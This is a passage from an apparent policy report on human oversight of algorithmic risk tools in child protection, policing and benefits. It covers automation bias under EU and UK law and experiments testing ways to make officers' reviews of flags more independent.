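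SCHUFA is least helpful when the software raises no flag. A woman given a low VioGén rating could still argue that it largely determined how little protection she got, because the rating is an output about her in particular. If software leaves someone off a list, it is much harder to identify a decision.

The text of Article 22 could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it, and the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the amended article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft from the member states dropped this change.

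### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. An agency's admission that its software involves profiling would therefore be relevant in a dispute like the one over the Home Office's IPIC tool, though it wouldn't settle it.

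The Act added the word "meaningful" to the statute but didn't define it. The ICO had already said in 2020, under the old rule, that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a person has rubber-stamped it. A bigger change may be that ministers can now make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. They could require a reviewer to have enough time to read the file, or declare that a quick check is sufficient.

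Whether the law treats a human decision as real also matters less than before, because the Act lifted the general ban on significant automated decisions, though stricter conditions apply to those using sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An organisation that decides by software alone must still inform people and let them make their case, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

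The EU's AI Act is meant to prepare the person who decides in advance, while data-protection authorities usually ask afterwards whether a person really decided. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse its output, so an officer using an advisory system must be able to ignore a flag. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer, such as a police force, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

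Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names, and they find that choice somewhat arbitrary because overseers can also be too sceptical. A provider could satisfy Article 14 with a screen that casts doubt on every output, but the agency and the public would suffer if officers then dismissed correct flags. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of mistake because it at least leaves people in control.

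The high-risk list covers many tools used in policing, migration, asylum, public benefits and the courts. It includes police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which is VioGén's purpose, but it doesn't specifically name child-protection screening. Unlike Article 22, the Act applies only to software that meets its definition of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring system probably doesn't meet it, and the same may be true of other tools with fixed formulas.

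Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise an exception that lets providers classify some listed systems as not high-risk. One ground for the exception is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The red banner seems to fit, since it appears after the officer has decided, but they object that automation bias could still affect the review. However, the exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as most software that scores a family or a suspect does.

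These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers agreed in May on a new timetable, which moves the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* explains that the Council, which represents the member states, had promised to approve the agreed text. The oversight rules will therefore bind police forces and immigration offices sixteen months later than planned.

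### Proving automation bias

Suppose a family complains that an officer followed a false flag without thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a single decision could prove automation bias, because a person can make the same mistake for other reasons. Researchers establish bias by comparing many decisions, usually in experiments, but re-enacting an office's work for a court case would probably cost too much. A standard psychological test might one day help, but psychologists still argue about how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour.

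They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review. An expert could check what the agency told its officers about automation bias, or use time stamps to see whether officers accepted outputs too quickly to have read the file. This is more practical than an experiment, but it shows only that officers were likely to defer, not that one did in the family's case.

It may also be unclear whether the output was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the promised minimum. An overseer who accepts the list might be deferring to the software, or she might reasonably think that a difference of one person shows very little. EU discrimination law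 doesn't bind her to the provider's threshold.

Responsibility is just as hard to assign. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office. In the invented case, the supplier may have designed the red banner, but the county was responsible for the backlog and the weekly list. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have to address the causes they control, and that a warning in the manual isn't enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Experiments support their argument, since training and instructions haven't reliably prevented automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research, so that the duty can change with the evidence.

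Even an agency that does all this could fall under Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the SCHUFA test applies to the whole decision process, so a decision can count as automated even with a well-trained overseer if the score still largely determines the result.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks lawmakers are trying to fix the wrong problem. If people can't reliably correct a tool, requiring them to oversee it makes the tool look safer than it is and makes it easier for an agency to adopt.

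Green uses a 2016 judgment by Wisconsin's supreme court as an example. The court doubted the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, the risk tool, but allowed judges to consider it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may change one, the court's doubts still apply.

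His alternative has two stages. An agency would first have to justify the tool in writing. It couldn't use a tool that violates basic rights, however good the oversight. Its use of other tools would depend on how trustworthy the tool is and how much discretion the decision needs. The agency couldn't use an untrustworthy tool for decisions that need a lot of discretion, but it could let a trustworthy one largely make routine decisions by itself. In cases between these, people would decide alone unless research showed that the tool improved their decisions. The agency would have to test this in experiments, first with laypeople and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring overrides afterwards.

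In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the written case before the agency could use the tool. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the data, instead of requiring a family to prove automation bias. Its weak point is the experiments before launch. A call screener who corrects the tool in a quiet room may not do so with eleven reports waiting, so the later monitoring is probably more important. Green may also be too pessimistic about people's abilities, since staff in Allegheny and radiologists in Germany often departed from their tools. But nobody knew this until researchers checked, which supports his demand for evidence.

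### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The EDPS's 2025 paper, which doesn't offer a legal interpretation, lists assumptions that lead agencies to expect too much of human oversight. One is that no automated decision takes place if a person supervises the system. The paper gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but reportedly often followed the rating, though that alone doesn't prove they were wrong to. More usefully, the EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume that the system is effectively deciding and design its safeguards accordingly. The Austrian court came close to the opposite presumption when it asked for signs that advisers would defer to the system.

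Another assumption is that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. Software may be unable to detect cases it cannot assess properly. Unless its designers have provided for them, the officer gets an ordinary score or no flag at all. The EDPS suggests that a benefits system should alert staff when, for example, official income records conflict with the claimant's declaration.

Explanations may not help officers spot errors, though agencies may also expect them to. In an experiment the paper describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. An officer might likewise find a flag more convincing because the screen lists two earlier reports, even if both concerned somebody else.

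The EDPS also warns against treating oversight as a remedy for a bad tool. If software wrongly picks someone out for arrest, an officer may notice the mistake and release them, but that person has still been arrested. Reviewers may also work towards a different goal. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded the number of notices, and many sent notices out without properly reviewing them.

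### What a reviewer can still provide

A reviewer can be worth having even if she rarely corrects the tool. Software applies the same rules to everyone, but she can respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing those rules. People can also tell her their side, and she can give reasons and answer for the result. Green accepts part of this argument. He agrees that individual justice needs human judgment where a decision depends on ethics or context, and he doesn't want to leave such decisions to software.

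The Austrian job centres were a good example, at least on paper. Advisers met the job seeker, and had to record any disagreement about the assessment and explain their reasoning. A job seeker could mention a qualification that the software's three-point education scale left out, and could complain to an ombudsman. This gave the adviser a reason to depart from the score even without spotting a flaw in it.

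But a hearing does little good if the person conducting it can't change the result, and a reviewer who never hears from the affected person, as with IPIC, can't provide a hearing. A named officer may also end up in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system's error. Green reports that after Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

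## Trials of ways to make officers' review more independent

One popular idea is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the tool's output. The officer in the invented child-protection office had in effect done this when she marked the report for closure before the red banner appeared, but she still ordered the visit. Experiments likewise suggest that judging first gives people little protection once they see wrong advice, although their judgements are better before they see it than after.

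### Judging before seeing the advice

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Participants also received an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the assessment.

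In the third case, where the assessment was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing it got the answer right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. After the people who judged first saw the assessment, only 43% of their final answers were right, compared with 34% in the other group at the same step, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment outright. Judging from the published counts, another 67 chose "medium", although most of the statements clearly pointed one way. A false flag might similarly lead an officer to compromise by phoning the family or referring the case to a superior, and the agency might mistake this for independent judgement.

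A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine easier cases, had much the same result. Of the participants who judged the cases before seeing the advice, 31% gave the right final answer in all three cases where the advice was wrong, compared with 30% of the others. All the participants were laypeople, so officials might hold to their first view more firmly.

The first judgement is still worth recording, because someone else can use it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people decide first, the AI then offers a second opinion, and an auditor or committee settles any disagreement. They didn't test the last step, and it could be expensive for a tool that flags only cases officers have passed, because every flag would be a disagreement.

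### Prompts that interrupt quick agreement

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features on an everyday task. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the three forcing designs, the AI's suggestion appeared only when participants clicked a button, only after they had answered for themselves, or only after a 30-second wait. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately,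 or had no AI. The table shows how often participants in each condition picked the right ingredient to replace.

| Design | Right, all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly helped when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly. Making people wait seems to have helped about as much as making them answer first, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

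The near-tie in the first column also means that if forcing improved the answers on the meals the AI got wrong, it must have lowered accuracy on the others. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. An agency that chose the design its officers liked best could therefore end up with the one that misled them most.

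Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot designs, cites a 373-participant experiment on AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Judging that risk is much closer to an officer's task than choosing ingredients is, so an agency shouldn't assume that a pop-up asking "are you sure?" will work.

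### Explanations, confidence levels and wording

Explanations can make a bad flag more convincing, as they did for the clinicians who chose antidepressants. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

One reason may be that explanations often take too long to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. "High risk because of family history" doesn't meet that condition, because the officer has to read the whole history to check it. "Two earlier reports, both about a half-brother" would meet it if each report were linked. Neither explanation helps with a file that has no flag, because there is nothing to explain.

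The EDPS recommends confidence scores, which estimate how likely the system's output is to be correct. In the meal experiment, some participants saw one whenever the AI's confidence was low, but they did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

The wording of the flag may matter more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline and asked them to send either medical help or the police. Some participants received advice from an AI system biased to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

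A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling by 2.8, while a biased flag had no significant effect. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men with recommendations, but did not differ significantly with flags.

An agency could switch from recommendations to flags just by replacing "visit recommended" with "two earlier reports on file". But the milder wording also weakened good advice. When the system was unbiased, a recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.7, and a flag by only 1.6. Milder wording will probably make it easier for officers to ignore correct flags as well as false ones.

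### Warnings, training and practice with errors

Vicente and Matute had 175 students play doctors and classify tissue samples by colour, with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. Before starting, some students were told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others were told that 80% were correct, and the rest were told nothing about its accuracy. On the samples that the AI got wrong, students told how often it was wrong made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told how often it was correct and 29% for those told nothing. The only significant difference was between the students told how often it was wrong and those told nothing, and only in the second half of the task.

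The warning didn't seem to make students reject correct advice. General awareness that the AI made mistakes did not have the same effect as the warning. Students who had received no information later guessed the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they had followed its mistakes more often than the other students. In a further experiment, people who received a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

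For a flagging tool, the choice of figure may matter as much as the wording. The tool in the worked example correctly classifies about 95% of the cases that officers passed, but 89% of its flags are false alarms. An agency that wants officers to check flags should tell them the false-alarm figure. To keep them alert to unflagged cases, it should add that the tool misses 20 of the 80 serious cases that officers overlooked.

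The evidence for training officers to recognise their own biases is more mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental-health professionals trained this way made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases. Another study found no improvement among medical students. Neither study involved AI, and the written cases in the successful trial were designed to test for the errors the training covered.

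*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Vicente and Matute mention studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed it less afterwards, but they also warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use it. A course that shows officers only the tool's failures could make them too reluctant as well, so it should also include cases where the tool is right and let officers work out whether each flag is correct.

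### Accountability for the process or the outcome

Holding officers accountable for outcomes could make them defer to the AI's flags more, since they expect more blame for a missed case than for a needless visit. If a supervisor instead asks whether an officer opened the records and what she found there, the officer can no longer avoid blame by ordering a visit without reading them.

The evidence for process accountability is indirect. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice, which suggests that people give credit for a careful process, but that experiment measured blame, not the quality of decisions. Process accountability can also become a formality.

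### Why more discretion can make decisions worse

Many of these remedies aim to make officers freer to disagree with the tool. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) shows how this can go wrong. The study's 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, used short profiles to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. They could choose a recommendation from an algorithm or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

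When participants couldn't adjust the recommendation, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their predictions were slightly worse, missing the pupil's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't adjust it.

Participants adjusted 63% of the recommendations, but they adjusted those with the largest errors slightly less often (60%) than those with smaller errors (64%). They also made smaller changes to the recommendations with the largest errors.

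Some simple algebra explains why this can happen. Let *e* be the error in a recommendation and *d* the change that a person makes. The squared error goes from *e*² to (*e* + *d*)², which equals *e*² + 2*ed* + *d*². If people's changes have nothing to do with the error, the middle term averages out to zero and the result gets worse by *d*². Changes help only if they go against the error often enough for the middle term to outweigh *d*². (The experiment measured distance and not squared distance, but the problem is similar.)

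Participants had little chance of achieving this, because they worked from the same profile as the algorithm and got no feedback. The largest errors probably concerned pupils who did much better or worse than others like them for reasons not in the profile. The loss of 0.6 percentiles is small, but the increase in uptake makes it more worrying, because permission to override may persuade an agency to adopt a tool that its officers then fail to improve.

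Removing human judgment can worsen results when people have information the software lacks. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally assign cases to legal analysts. For a random group of analysts, an algorithm assigned the cases without the managers' input. Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time when managers assigned them, and the rate was about 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, partly using knowledge that wasn't in the agency's data.

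This experiment concerned who should handle a case, not whether to believe a flag. Still, it suggests that before giving officers more freedom to override a tool, an agency could check whether they have relevant information that the tool lacks, as Allegheny's screeners did.

### Trials in working agencies

Recent randomised trials in child protection have had encouraging results for tools that leave officers some discretion. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. There was no sign that it widened racial disparities.

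In another randomised trial (N = 4,681), Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) gave child-protection workers algorithmic support. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency's surveillance of Black children decreased. Injury admissions are a better measure than later reports because they don't depend on a neighbour calling the hotline. In Northampton, reports might also have fallen partly because more children were no longer living at home.

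Both trials compared having a tool with not having one, so they don't show whether staff corrected the tool's mistakes, or whether a different way of reviewing its scores would have helped them do so. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. Its randomised trial suggests that AI may make benefits adjudicators' decisions more alike, but that would also happen if they all copied the same wrong answer.

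EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that, in an experiment, human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. In workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some of the staff may not have seen the discriminatory advice as a mistake to correct.

### Changes to the office

The remaining remedies would change how the office works. Judging by the published research, they are mostly proposals, and no trial with officers seems to have measured their effect on corrective overrides.

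An agency could require officers to give reasons for accepting a flag as well as for rejecting it, unlike the UK's immigration tool, which requires them only for rejections. If each reason takes one minute to write, the 550 flags in the worked example would take about nine hours. The bigger problem is that people can write a reason after making up their minds. *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers rationalised departures from the score by saying that the algorithm put too much emphasis on the past. That may be true of the tool in general, but it doesn't distinguish one family from another. The form should therefore ask for a fact about the case and where the officer found it.

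A second reviewer who can't see the flag would not be influenced by it. The agency would have to hide the score and the first officer's decision but still show the records the software found, which may be the most useful part of the flag. It would also have to mix in unflagged files, or the reviewer would soon realize that every file she received had been flagged. Reviewing 50 flagged and 50 unflagged files would take about 33 hours at 20 minutes per file. The nearest evidence comes from the Swedish screening trial in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. But two officers reading the same incomplete file could easily share a mistake that two people looking at a scan would not.

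An agency could measure both kinds of error directly by planting test cases. It could take closed cases with well-established facts, add a false flag to some harmless ones and remove the flag from some dangerous ones. Officers would need to work on them in a copy of the system so that nobody visited a real family by mistake. Twenty planted cases are too few to judge one officer. If she followed half of the false flags, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. With 400 cases across the whole office, it would be about 5 points, but the work would take about 133 hours. Officers who guess that a case is a test may also be more careful than usual.

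With these cases, an agency could monitor corrective overrides. It should separately track the shares of wrong and correct flags that officers dismiss. If both are 60%, officers are dismissing flags often but not selectively, much as the Zurich students adjusted recommendations.

Smaller caseloads would address the shortage of attention that earlier experiments identified, but they are also the most expensive remedy. If an officer spends half an hour on each of 12 reports a day, ten more minutes per report adds two hours, so the agency needs a third more officers. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that systems introduced to save time can make officials more likely to defer to them. An agency that buys a tool to cut staff may therefore leave its officers too little time to check the tool's output.

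*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also proposes that overriding a system should not harm an officer's career. In the earlier blame calculation, this would reduce the harm to an officer from a miss. An agency could limit the protection to officers who recorded what they had checked, and extend it to those who acted on a case without a flag. The agency would then have to accept responsibility when a carefully reviewed case ended badly, which some agencies may be reluctant to do.

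In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose bringing in human experts through appeals. This could help someone a tool had wrongly flagged, if they knew about the flag, but a neglected seven-year-old whom the tool had missed would not appeal.

### One flag through a redesigned review

Suppose the teacher's report about the missing lunches reaches an office that has adopted several of these measures. The officer first records that she would close the case, and the software locks her answer. Experiments support recording her view before the advice can distort it, but they give little reason to expect that she will keep that view after seeing the advice.

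The screen then shows a plain notice instead of the red banner: "Two earlier reports and a clinic stay on file. About nine in ten notices like this are false alarms." Each item links to the original record. Experiments give some support for the descriptive wording, the emphasis on errors and the easily checked explanation, but none of that evidence comes from child-protection offices, and nobody has tested the three together.

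She opens the records and writes that she is closing the case because the half-brother has moved away and the clinic stay was six years ago. Ordering a visit would have required the same amount of writing. Neither this step nor the supervisor's new list has been tested. The new list contains a random sample of visits and closures instead of only dismissed flags.

Because she still disagrees with the tool, the file goes to a second officer, who sees the records but not the score or her decision. He also wants to close the file, so the office closes it. Evidence from breast screening supports this second review only indirectly. Someone then corrects the record of who lives at the address, because otherwise the next phone call might trigger the same flag.

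The second reading takes 20 minutes and saves two colleagues a trip, but doing it for all 550 flags would take 183 hours. Its benefit depends on how independent the two officers' judgments are. In the earlier example, one officer rereading the flagged files mistakenly found an innocent explanation in 12 of the 60 serious cases, and visited 98 of the 490 harmless families. If two officers must agree to close a case, and they make their mistakes independently, only two or three serious cases are wrongly closed, but needless visits rise to about 176. If the same gaps in the records mislead both officers, the second adds almost nothing. The office could use planted cases to find out which situation is closer to its own.
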